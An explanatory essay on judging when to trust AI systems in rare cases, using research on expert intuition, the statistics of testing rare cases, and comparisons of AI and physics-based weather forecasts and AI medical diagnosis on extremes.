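# When to trust an AI system's judgment in rare situations

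## When human expert intuition deserves trust

AI systems now make many judgments that human experts used to make, and on a growing number of tests they are more accurate than the experts. A system is superhuman on average if it is more accurate than human experts over the whole mix of cases in a test, but it may still do badly on a particular kind of case. If one case in a hundred is of some unusual type, a system that gets all of those cases wrong loses only one percentage point of accuracy. So a person deciding whether to act on the system's answer may have to judge how much an excellent track record should count when the case at hand is unlike nearly everything in that record.

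The problem arises for AI judges, reward models and AI advisors. An AI judge grades or compares the outputs of people or other models, such as by picking the better of two essays. A reward model scores outputs, and developers train another model to maximise that score or use it to select among outputs. An AI advisor gives answers that a person or institution may act on, such as a diagnosis. All three learned from a training distribution, the mix of cases that supplied their training examples, in which some types of case are common and others nearly absent. A case is rare if its type makes up a very small share of the training or test cases.

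Psychologists have studied the same problem in people for decades. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that whether a professional's intuition deserves trust should be judged by the environment the professional works in and how they learned it. The professional's own confidence is not much help. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus, dating from the 1990s, that expert skill in decision making is real but emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

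### Two research traditions

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree. Klein comes from naturalistic decision making, whose researchers study experienced professionals at work and tend to admire them. The field grew out of research on chess. Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly picked out the promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered the best ones. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight, which take about a decade of serious play to learn. Kahneman comes from the heuristics and biases tradition, whose researchers mostly run experiments in which intuition goes wrong. They trace their scepticism to a 1954 review by Paul Meehl, in which simple formulas nearly always predicted outcomes better than clinicians did.

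Klein started with a study of firefighters, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988). The researchers interviewed 26 officers, who had 23 years of experience on average, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have done more than one thing. They expected to hear about hard choices, but the officers mostly said they had not made any. At 127 of these points, the officers recognised the situation as a familiar type, and the usual response came to mind with it. The researchers found signs of officers comparing options side by side in less than 12% of cases. When an officer had doubts, he would imagine carrying out the action, and if it went badly, he changed it or moved on to the next idea. The researchers named this a recognition-primed decision.

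One of the incidents shows recognition working in an odd case. An officer led his crew into a burning house, found what looked like the seat of the fire at the back, and had water put on it. The water did less than it should have, and the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. The officer put his decision down to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues give a more ordinary explanation, that he noticed the heat, the noise and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they normally do.

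In a less flattering incident, a commander arrived at a highway overpass where a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the supports of a sign. He rejected the standard harness and the standard backup because both strap on from the front and she was lying face down. In under a minute, he had decided to use a ladder belt instead. Ladder belts are made for firefighters in thick coats, so the woman slid through hers and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander was right that the standard tools were unsuitable, but he chose a bad replacement, and he realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have worked.

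The study is good evidence of how experienced commanders decide, but much weaker evidence that they decide well. The interviews relied on memory, and the researchers said explicitly that they were studying the decision process, not whether the decisions were correct. More generally, as Kahneman and Klein acknowledge, research in the naturalistic tradition mostly identifies experts by asking their peers. This method is unreliable. When Burgman, McBride and colleagues asked experts to predict how they and their peers would score on sets of questions, the experts agreed about who was good, but their ranking was a poor guide to the scores.

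### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

Both men accept Simon's account of skilled intuition. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer. Simon wrote that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A nurse recognizes that a baby is ill much as a child recognizes that an animal is a dog, and neither needs to be able to name the cues.

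If that is right, an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the environment contains cues that are actually related to what the expert is judging, and the expert has had an adequate opportunity to learn them.

The first condition is environment validity, meaning how stably the available cues are related to the outcomes. Nursing in neonatal intensive care is the standard example of high validity. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses who could spot babies developing life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they did it. The researchers went through particular incidents with them and drew out a set of cues, including several that no nursing or medical publication had described. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so someone with excellent judgment about adult patients could have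 drawn the opposite conclusion about those babies. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which then went into a training programme.

Stock picking, by contrast, gives experts no stable cues to learn. If public information could predict how a particular share will do, traders would already have acted on it and the price would reflect it. Long-term political forecasting looks similar. Philip Tetlock followed expert forecasters for some fifteen years and found them no better at long-range political predictions than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment and conclude that the task is impossible. To support this, they ask what the twentieth century would have looked like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. They are probably right about the long run, but a record of failure is not enough to show that the task is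 impossible, because experts can also fail by missing cues that were there.

An environment can have high validity even when outcomes are uncertain. Poker involves a lot of luck, but it counts as a high-validity environment because skilled players reliably find better bets, even though many of those bets lose.

The second condition is prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. For AI systems, it helps to split this condition into feedback validity and coverage. Feedback validity is how well the feedback tracks whether a judgment was right (in some settings it is actively misleading). Coverage is whether the practice and feedback included the type of case being judged. A judge can have years of prompt, accurate feedback but no coverage of the case at hand. Kahneman and Klein's example is a skyscraper fire in which the heat shielding around the building's supports had been damaged,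 which the firefighters did not expect. Fire and steel behaved as regularly there as anywhere, and the firefighters may have had decades of good practice, but none of it was on buildings in that condition.

The fire commander study includes a case of this kind, a blaze at an oil pumping station that took a week to contain and was unlike anything the local officers had handled. Klein and colleagues did not count them as experts for that fire. In the other incidents, commanders settled 117 of 134 decision points (87%) by recognition. At the pumping station, the officers settled 10 of 22 (45%) that way. For the rest they deliberated or had to invent options, and they eventually called in consultants. Some of the difference must come from having more time and from several departments deciding as a group, rather than from novelty. Still, it is consistent with the officers recognizing that they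 had run out of familiar patterns and slowing down.

### Fractionated expertise

Most professions involve several tasks, and the conditions can hold for one task but not another. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had paid too little attention to this. In his theory, competence has five components: domain knowledge, psychological traits, cognitive skills, decision strategies and a task with suitable characteristics. The first four belong to the expert, and they cannot make up for an unsuitable task.

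Shanteau sorted occupations by how well their experienced members perform. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did badly. He then looked for features of the work that separated the groups, and found that predictable outcomes, plenty of experience, good feedback and material that does not change while the expert examines it all favoured skill. It also helped if the task was repetitive, could be broken into parts, or concerned things rather than people's behaviour. None of these features is decisive alone (a test pilot's material does change), but a soil judge's work has nearly all of them and a psychiatrist's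 has very few.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein use the term fractionated expertise for real skill in some of a profession's tasks and none in others, and they think it is the rule. Auditors, for example, may be expert with hard data such as accounts receivable but much less so with signs of fraud. The evidence for that split is thin, since it comes from a personal communication from Shanteau. *An introduction to the second edition of the Cambridge Handbook of Expertise* cites a finding that weakly suggests the same thing, that expert auditors' assessments differed more from each other than those of less experienced auditors did. This would be surprising if years on the job had taught the experts all the same valid cues.

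Weather forecasting is a cleaner case because forecasts can be checked against the actual weather. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (Stewart et al., 1997) found that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate and that forecasters largely agreed. Accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters, and how predictable the task was proved an excellent indicator of accuracy. Hail is one of the harder tasks, and forecasters do worse on it than on routine temperature and rain.

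Microbursts, short and violent downdraughts that can bring down an aircraft near the ground, seem harder still. In *Effects of Stress on Judgment and Decision Making In Dynamic Tasks*, Hammond and Lusk (1991) report on research meteorologists who had worked together for years. When these experts watched storms develop under realistic conditions, their agreement about the value of the cue they considered most important was close to zero. The study measured agreement, not accuracy, but experts who read the same cue in the same storm differently cannot all be right.

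Fractionated expertise is dangerous because neither the professional nor an observer can easily see where the skill ends. A financial analyst may be skilled at judging whether a firm will do well commercially but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Both judgments draw on much of the same knowledge, and the analyst will probably sound equally fluent giving either. In an interview for McKinsey's *Strategic decisions*, Kahneman said that experts do not know exactly where the boundaries of their expertise are, and that he would be wary of their intuition except on things they had dealt with a lot.

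### Why confidence is a poor guide

Experts may feel just as sure when they go beyond the limits of their skill. As a young psychologist in the Israel Defense Forces in the 1950s, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training using field tests and an interview. After each assessment, he felt strongly that he knew the person and could tell how they would do in training and eventually in combat. Statistics from the officer school later showed that the assessments had almost no validity. He still felt just as sure about each new candidate, and he named this experience the illusion of validity.

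According to Kahneman and Klein, people feel confident when the information they have is coherent, whether or not it is reliable. Several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another therefore produce a lot of confidence. A wrong answer can also come to mind as easily as a right one. For example, suppose a bat and ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked the price of the ball, most people immediately think of ten cents, but the answer is five. About half the students at top American universities get this wrong, as do up to 90% at somewhat less selective ones, although checking the answer takes a few seconds.

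People, experts included, do not appear to be very good at sensing when their own judgment is faulty, yet the fire commanders did seem to know when something was off. Kahneman and Klein resolve this apparent conflict with a distinction that matters for rare cases. Sensing that one's own judgment is faulty is a different ability from noticing that a situation breaks a familiar pattern, which experts can be very good at. The officer in the burning house noticed something about the house, and some physicians are known for realising that a patient fits no familiar category and that they need to search deliberately for the diagnosis. Kahneman had no such anomaly to notice at the officer school, because the candidates looked perfectly ordinary.

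Experts depend on a case looking strange to warn them that it lies outside their skill, so they may get no warning when such a case looks normal.

Experts in some fields, such as weather forecasting, engineering and logistics, typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence. A structural engineer, for example, knows that an engineer who works with other materials may be the right person to ask. Kahneman and Klein connect this restraint with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. These experts may have learned the limits of their competence much as they learned their skills, by being visibly wrong.

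Kahneman and Klein never fully agreed about unusual problems. In the McKinsey interview, Kahneman said he would trust intuition less than Klein does when a problem is unique or nearly unique. Klein thinks most corporate decisions fall short of high validity but have enough structure for an executive's intuition to be worth hearing. Even he says people should treat a gut feeling as one important data point and deliberately test whether it makes sense in the context before acting on it.

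### Where the comparison with AI systems runs out

Kahneman and Klein wrote about human judgments that come to mind without visible steps. AI systems differ from the nurse and the fire commander in ways that could make an unusual case safer or more dangerous.

Many current AI models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Checking those steps doesn't require a record of similar cases, just as checking the price of the ball doesn't. How much this helps depends on whether the steps can be checked and whether they actually produced the answer. People are unreliable when they explain their own decisions, so a model's explanation should not be accepted without question either.

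An AI system may also have had far more practice than any person could. Chase and Simon's chess masters needed roughly 10,000 hours of practice, and a model can train on more cases than a physician will see in a lifetime. But even a huge training set may contain only a handful of cases of the type in question.

Unlike a fire commander, a model can easily be given the same case a hundred times with no memory of the earlier attempts. A tester can also change one detail at a time to see what the answer depends on. Human judges often reach different conclusions when they see the same case information twice, so a model's consistency has some value, though it can also be consistently wrong.

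Because of these differences, none of the conditions automatically carries over to an AI system. Environment validity needs rechecking for the particular type of case, because a system may pick up weak cues that people miss, and a cue that works in common cases may fail or even reverse in rare ones, as some signs of infection do between adults and newborns. Feedback validity needs rechecking because the nurse learned from blood tests and the commander from burning buildings, whereas a reward model may have learned from people's opinions of an answer. Coverage has to be established for the type of case at hand, not inferred from the size of the training set. It is also unclear whether a given system has anything like the commander's sense that heat and quiet do not belong together, and whether its stated confidence, unlike Kahneman's at the officer school, falls when its accuracy does.

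## Test the rare cases separately from the average

An AI system's overall accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracy on each type of case. If type $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the test cases, and the system gets a fraction $a_i$ of those right, then its overall accuracy across $k$ types is

$$A = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_k a_k$$

$A$ depends on the mix of cases, so the same system can score higher in one hospital than in another just because the patients differ.

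In a hypothetical set of 10,000 cases, 9,950 are ordinary and 50 are rare. An AI advisor gets 96% of the ordinary cases right but only 50% of the rare ones. A human expert gets 90% of the ordinary cases right and 85% of the rare ones. An error does 1 unit of harm in an ordinary case and 1,000 units in a rare one.

| | AI advisor | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors on 9,950 ordinary cases | 398 | 995 |
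| Expected errors on 50 rare cases | 25 | 7.5 |
| Overall accuracy | 95.8% | 90.0% |
| Total cost of errors | 25,398 | 8,495 |

On average, the AI advisor is almost six percentage points more accurate than the human, but its errors do three times as much damage. Its overall accuracy barely reflects this, because getting every rare case right instead of wrong would have raised its score only from 95.5% to 96.0%.

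The result holds for factors far smaller than 1,000. The AI makes 597 fewer ordinary errors than the human and 17.5 more rare ones, so the human does less total harm whenever a rare error is more than about 34 times as harmful as an ordinary one (597 divided by 17.5). That ratio isn't unusual in medicine, where an ordinary error may mean an unnecessary blood test and a rare one may mean a death.

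The comparison also changes if rare cases become more common. Even if all errors were equally serious, the human would be more accurate overall once rare cases exceeded about 15% of the total. This could happen if a system tested in quiet times is used in a crisis, when unusual cases arrive together.

### How many rare cases a test needs

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 cases at random from this mix. About five will be rare, and the AI will get two or three of them wrong. Those errors are hard to notice among the forty or so it makes on ordinary cases. A random test of 200 cases has a 37% chance of including no rare cases.

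Looking at the rare cases separately solves only part of the problem, because a handful of successes is weak evidence. If the system's true failure rate on rare cases is $p$, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent rare cases without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%. Any higher failure rate would have made a perfect run less likely than that. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

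$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a system handles 50 rare cases without a failure, its failure rate on rare cases could still be as high as about 6%. A single failure in those 50 would raise that upper bound to about 9%. A random test of 1,000 cases would contain five rare ones on average, and if the system handled all five correctly, its failure rate on rare cases could still be as high as 45%. This last figure comes from the exact equation because the approximation is too rough for so few cases.

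To show that the failure rate on rare cases is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 of them without a failure. If one case in 200 is rare, as in the example, a random test would need about 600,000 cases to include that many.

Other questions about rare cases take far fewer tests to answer. The human in the example gets 15% of rare cases wrong. If that figure is accurate, nineteen flawless rare cases would be enough to put the AI's failure rate below the human's. Very bad performance takes even fewer cases to detect. A system that gets half of the rare cases wrong has only a 3% chance of getting five in a row right, so testing a handful of rare cases separately would probably have exposed the AI in the example.

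The rule of three assumes the cases are independent and come from the same population as the cases the system will handle in use. Fifty scans of one patient's unusual tumour are closer to one case than to fifty. Running the system fifty times on the same rare case doesn't provide fifty independent cases either.

### Collecting rare cases on purpose

The obvious remedy is to oversample, which means including more rare cases in the test than would turn up by chance. On a test of 500 ordinary and 500 rare cases, the AI in the example would score 73% and the human 87.5%. Neither score is their accuracy in practice, but the tester can calculate the AI's practical average by weighting its accuracy on each type of case by that type's real share: 0.995 × 96% + 0.005 × 50% = 95.8%.

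Oversampling makes the estimate for rare cases far more precise. With 500 rare cases, the margin of error on the AI's 50% is about 4 percentage points, compared with about 44 points for the five that a random test of the same size would contain. The margin on ordinary cases grows only slightly, from 1.2 points to 1.7.

Testers can oversample a rare type of case only if they have thought of it in advance and can recognise examples of it. The cases they collect also have to resemble the rare cases the system will actually meet. This is doubtful if the cases come from an archive, because people tend to write up cases that were striking or eventually solved. If testers invent cases, or edit ordinary ones to make them unusual, the result also depends on whether those cases are realistic.

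The real share of rare cases matters little here. If it were 2% instead of 0.5%, the AI's overall accuracy would be 95.1% instead of 95.8%, and its accuracy on rare cases would still be 50%. A tester who is unsure of the share can report the accuracy for each type of case and let users apply their own estimates of the share.

The easiest choice to get wrong is how to select the rare cases. Suppose a tester collects only patients who turned out to have a particular rare disease. A doctor who diagnoses everybody with that disease will score 100%. To detect this, the test also has to include patients who looked much the same at the start but turned out to have something else. Weather researchers have studied this problem carefully because it affects the best-documented comparison of AI systems with an established alternative on rare events.

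### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting is a good way to study this question because the outcome is known within days and there are millions of forecasts to check. Established physics-based models use equations to calculate how the atmosphere will move, while AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It also tests versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather set up for operational use.

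They defined records as values outside the range of the AI models' training data for that place and time of year. They used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model and divides the world into cells a quarter of a degree wide. For every land cell outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they found the highest temperature between 1979 and 2017, the period that supplied nearly all of the training data. Any later temperature above that maximum counted as a heat record. They defined cold and wind records the same way. When a record was broken during the test, they kept the original threshold because the models had not been retrained on the new value.

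In 2020 this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The researchers checked 244,450 land cells twice a day, or about 179 million combinations of place and time. Heat records made up roughly 0.09% of these, a smaller share than the rare cases in the running example.

Across all cases in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast is made), but Pangu-Weather did not. All three AI models forecast wind speed more accurately than HRES at nearly every lead time.

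The ranking reversed for record-breaking events. HRES had smaller errors than every AI model for heat, cold and wind records at almost all lead times, and the gap was widest for forecasts a few days ahead, which are normally the easiest. The same pattern held in 2018, across seasons and climate zones, and when the researchers kept only the largest record in each cell and month, which removes some of the double counting of long heatwaves.

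The AI models' errors also grew almost in a straight line with the margin by which a record was broken. They forecast too little heat in hot records and too little cold in cold ones, as if there were a soft limit near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES had nearly the same error on cold records whatever the margin, and only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the physical equations in HRES, which still apply when the temperature passes an old maximum.

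They also found that the AI models tended to go wrong on the same records, possibly because the models had learned the same biases from the same training data. A second AI system may therefore miss the first one's mistakes. If one model forecasts that no record will be set and another agrees, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters. The same would apply to two AI advisors with similar training that agree about an unusual patient.

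As a counterexample, GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well. Zhang and colleagues mention that this may be because the storm resembled past extremes in other regions. GraphCast trained on weather from the whole world, so its training data could have included similar storms even though none had hit Dubai.

The Dubai case suggests that weather may need to be divided into types by whether the system had a chance to learn the pattern that produces the outcome, rather than by place and month. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that a local record may look like weather a model has seen elsewhere, and that an unfamiliar state of the atmosphere need not break any record. A test of records will miss unfamiliar states that don't break one.

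### The forecaster's dilemma

Someone who forecasts record heat every day will be right whenever record heat arrives. A test that includes only those days leaves out all the false alarms. This problem is called the forecaster's dilemma. When forecasters are tested only on extremes that actually happened, they get better scores by exaggerating.

Zhang and colleagues ran several checks for this problem. Overall errors were similar in size across the models, so none seemed to produce wildly exaggerated forecasts. They also compared precision (the share of forecast records that really happened) with recall (the share of real records that the model forecast). At the same recall, HRES had higher precision than the AI models. Finally, they selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, using only those in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast had forecast a record, and HRES was still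 more accurate.

These checks are useful but not conclusive. The last one leaves out every false alarm that HRES raised alone, which is the kind of error in dispute. The researchers also followed the usual practice of checking the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own analysis of the weather, so they did not judge the two by exactly the same data. But when they repeated the comparison with the operational AI models and checked every forecast against ECMWF's analysis, HRES still did better.

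Six months later, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including the original study's lead author, re-examined the problem in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* They checked 2022 forecasts from HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer AI model, Aurora, against the same analysis. HRES was generally best when they measured errors only on records that had happened, as in the original study. But when they used a score that also penalised false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all of the AI models at longer lead times.

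Their counts of misses and false alarms explain the reversal. Converted to a common scale, the results for heat look like this:

| Model | Records missed, per 100 that happened | False alarms, per 100 that happened |
|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82 | 18 |

HRES caught about twice as many heat records as Aurora and raised about nine times as many false alarms. As in the running example, which one is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Aurora is clearly better if a miss is as bad as a false alarm, HRES is better if a miss is ten times as bad, and the two break even at about 3.3 times. These totals combine forecasts from one to ten days ahead and use each forecast as issued, so the exact break-even figure is not reliable enough for planning.

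The score on which the AI models did better counts a false alarm about three times as heavily as a comparable miss. That seems backwards for a heatwave warning, and Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit users for whom a miss is worse. But the score on which HRES did better gives false alarms no weight at all, which is also wrong for almost everyone. A tester who reports a single number for rare cases has chosen how to weigh false alarms against misses, perhaps without noticing.

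The AI models miss so many records in large part because of how developers trained them. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If the record is 40 °C and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42 °C, the best forecast by this standard is 39 °C, which is below the record despite a 50% chance of breaking it. HRES gives one physically possible future instead of an average, so it can forecast 42 °C (or 36 °C).

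This also weakens the evidence for a ceiling. Van Velthoven and colleagues show that even a perfect forecast of the average will fall further short the more extreme the outcomes the tester selects. In the example, selecting the days that reached 42 °C makes the forecast of 39 look three degrees too low, although nothing was wrong with it. We should therefore expect the errors of a model that forecasts the average to grow with the margin by which a record is broken, whether or not the model can extrapolate.

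If the main problem is that the forecasts are too cautious, users might be able to correct for it, for example by issuing a warning when an AI model forecasts a temperature just short of the record. Biegert and colleagues found that all four models carried roughly the same amount of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather carried the least, and that most of the difference in scores came from over- or underprediction. An earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), recalibrated each model's forecasts before comparing them. GraphCast and Fuxi were the most informative in most settings, and the ranking was largely the same for record-breaking events. However, the researchers fitted the corrections to the same data that they used for scoring. A forecaster has to fit the correction to past records, and it may not work on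 the next one.

Zhang and colleagues were right to warn people against taking these models' single forecasts of extremes at face value. Someone who relied on those forecasts in 2022 would have missed at least 70% of heat records, compared with 47% using HRES. The group's stronger claim, that AI weather models have a structural problem with extrapolation, has held up less well.

### Newer weather models

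The AI models in the original study each gave one forecast. Newer ones produce an ensemble of several dozen possible futures, and the share that breaks a record gives the probability of a record. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar difficulties because they learn from the same historical data.

For heat, the evidence from October 2026 mostly contradicts this. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record fell, 0 if it didn't). The score covers every case, so it penalises false alarms as well as misses. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based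 ensemble by 24% and WeatherGen by 21%. Both improvements were at least as large as the same model's improvement on milder heat.

Some records were higher than every forecast in an ensemble, so the ensemble gave no indication of them. This happened for 39–45% of records with the physics-based ensemble, 9–17% with WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% with WeatherGen. During the July 2022 heatwave, the physics-based ensemble's forecasts for London half a day ahead were all too low, while WeatherGen still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

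Some of this advantage comes from correcting a known bias. When Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble, it missed about as few records as the AI models did. But the correction improved the ensemble's Brier score by only 14%, and the AI models stayed ahead on that measure.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on even more extreme cases, again over land in 2022. They raised the threshold until it was two standard deviations beyond the old record (measured by how much the monthly extremes at that place vary from year to year). On a score that combines the probability and severity of an extreme, the AI models' advantage over the physics-based ensemble in forecasting heat two days ahead grew from 18–34% at the record to 55–62% at the highest threshold.

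This is limited evidence that the AI models extrapolate well, because the extreme heat occurred in only 28 cases at the highest threshold, and neighbouring cells may have belonged to the same heatwave. By the rule of three, even a model that got 28 independent cases right could have a failure rate of up to 10%. Most of the improvement came from cases without such heat, because the physics-based ensemble forecast it about eight times too often and the AI models raised fewer false alarms. On the extremes that did happen, WeatherNext 2's full forecast was about 18% worse than the physics-based one.

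The gains were more convincing for cold. There were 203 cases at the highest threshold, and all four AI models did better than the physics-based ensemble at forecasting, two days ahead, the extremes that occurred. The wind results were mixed. GenCast-mini, a small AI model, did worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout, and WeatherNext 2 lost its advantage on the most extreme wind ten days ahead. Passing a test on record heat therefore doesn't show that an AI system would pass one on record wind.

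The results of these studies also depend on which record of the weather is used to check the forecasts. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis are both careful reconstructions of the weather in 2022, and they largely agree on ordinary days. But Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, and only 317,268 were in both. When they checked the forecasts against ERA5 instead, the AI models' advantage became inconsistent, and the physics-based ensemble did better on some measures. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models were again ahead, but by less. Half of the station records were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one.

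Measurement error is probably a general difficulty in testing rare cases. A small error in measuring the outcome hardly matters for ordinary cases, but it can decide whether a case counts as rare. Medicine has the same problem when pathologists disagree about an unusual tumour. A tester who finds that an AI system fails on 10% of rare cases should check how often the answer key is wrong before drawing conclusions.

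### Hard cases in medicine

In a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, the AI system's lead grew as the cases got harder, which seems to be the opposite of the original weather result. The system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI agents that work through a case together like a panel of doctors. An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the test. The system or the physician starts with limited information and must decide which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis.

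EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives separate results for complex and more typical cases. On 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

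The AI system was ahead of the physicians by 47 percentage points on the hard cases and 33 on the typical ones. Its accuracy was nearly the same on both. The lead was larger on the hard cases mostly because the physicians did 11 points worse on them.

MAI-DxO's success on the journal's puzzles is evidence against assuming that AI systems always do badly on difficult cases. It is weaker evidence about rare cases, because of how the researchers chose the cases and the physicians.

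The hard cases come from the journal's clinicopathological conferences, a long-running series in which an expert reasons through a real patient's illness before a pathologist reveals the answer. Editors choose instructive cases with a definite diagnosis, so the set is unlikely to include patients whose illness was never explained, or those who seemed puzzling but turned out to have a common virus. That makes it vulnerable to a medical version of the forecaster's dilemma. A system that leans towards exotic diagnoses could do well on these cases and then send ordinary patients for frightening and unnecessary tests. The emergency cases offer some protection, since a system that saw exotic diseases everywhere could hardly have scored 80% on them. But IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, describes the emergency cases as common visits. The two sets together can therefore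 still leave out patients who look ordinary but have something rare.

Hard cases are also not the same as rare ones. A common disease can be hard to diagnose when it presents in an unusual way, and a rare disease can be easy to recognise if it has one unmistakable sign. Cases that are rare in a clinic may even be well covered in a language model's training, because doctors write about them so much. Published puzzles are a familiar kind of text, whereas the only record of a confusing patient is usually some hurried notes. MAI-DxO might do well on the puzzles and badly on such patients, and its 83% score doesn't show whether it would.

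Neither headline score is broken down by how common the disease is, though a doctor with an unusual patient would want that breakdown. The 304 cases are enough to estimate the overall 83% to within about 4 points, but far too few to measure performance on any single disease, which might appear once or not at all. Grouping diseases into bands, such as those affecting fewer than one person in 100,000, would help a bit. But if 30 of the cases fell into that band and the system got them all right, its failure rate there could still be nearly 10%.

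As IT之家 notes, MAI-DxO beat generalists working alone, while cases like these normally go to specialists or to teams from several fields. The generalists' score of 36% is a fair measure of what a family doctor can do with a hard case and a search engine. But a hospital with such a patient would usually be choosing between the AI system and a referral, and the study didn't test a specialist team.

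Other results suggest that the size of an AI system's lead depends heavily on the test. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model diagnosing patients from their profiles and histories under emergency room conditions was right or close to right in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians. That 12-point lead is much smaller than the 33-point one, but the two aren't directly comparable because the studies used different models, patients and marking schemes.

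Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. If the hospital enrolls patients as they come, journal editors won't have selected the cases, and the study will measure false alarms as well as misses. But rare cases will again be scarce. If a disease affects one in 2,000 of the hospital's patients, a study of 10,000 people would include about five who have it.

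## Check whether the environment is regular enough

When there are too few rare cases to test a system on, people have to rely partly on an argument for why it should be right. That argument depends first on environment validity, which is how reliably the available information predicts the outcome. An AI advisor that reads all of a patient's notes will still do badly if nothing in them helps identify the illness.

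### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgment to looking through a lens. Someone predicting tomorrow's weather can't observe it directly and has to infer it from cues such as today's temperature. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes an early application by Kenneth Hammond. In 1955, he reported how well ten clinical psychologists could judge the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to an inkblot test. The median correlation between the psychologists' judgments and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

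Perhaps the psychologists used the inkblots badly, or perhaps inkblots contain little information about IQ. The lens model equation separates these explanations. It uses two weighted sums of the same cues, one that best predicts the outcomes and one that best reproduces the judge's answers. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give it as

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

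- $r_a$ is achievement, the correlation between the judgments and the true outcomes.
- $R_e$ is environmental predictability, the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that best predicts them.
- $R_s$ is consistency, the correlation between the judge's answers and the weighted sum that best reproduces them.
- $G$ is matching, the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the judge weights the cues much as the environment does.
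- $C$ is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is above zero if the judge successfully uses something the sums omit, such as an extra cue.

Karelaia and Hogarth collected these numbers for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. On average, $G$ was 0.81, $R_e$ was 0.79, $R_s$ was 0.80 and $C$ was 0.05. For a judge with exactly these values, the first term is 0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80 = 0.51 and the second adds 0.02, so achievement is 0.53.

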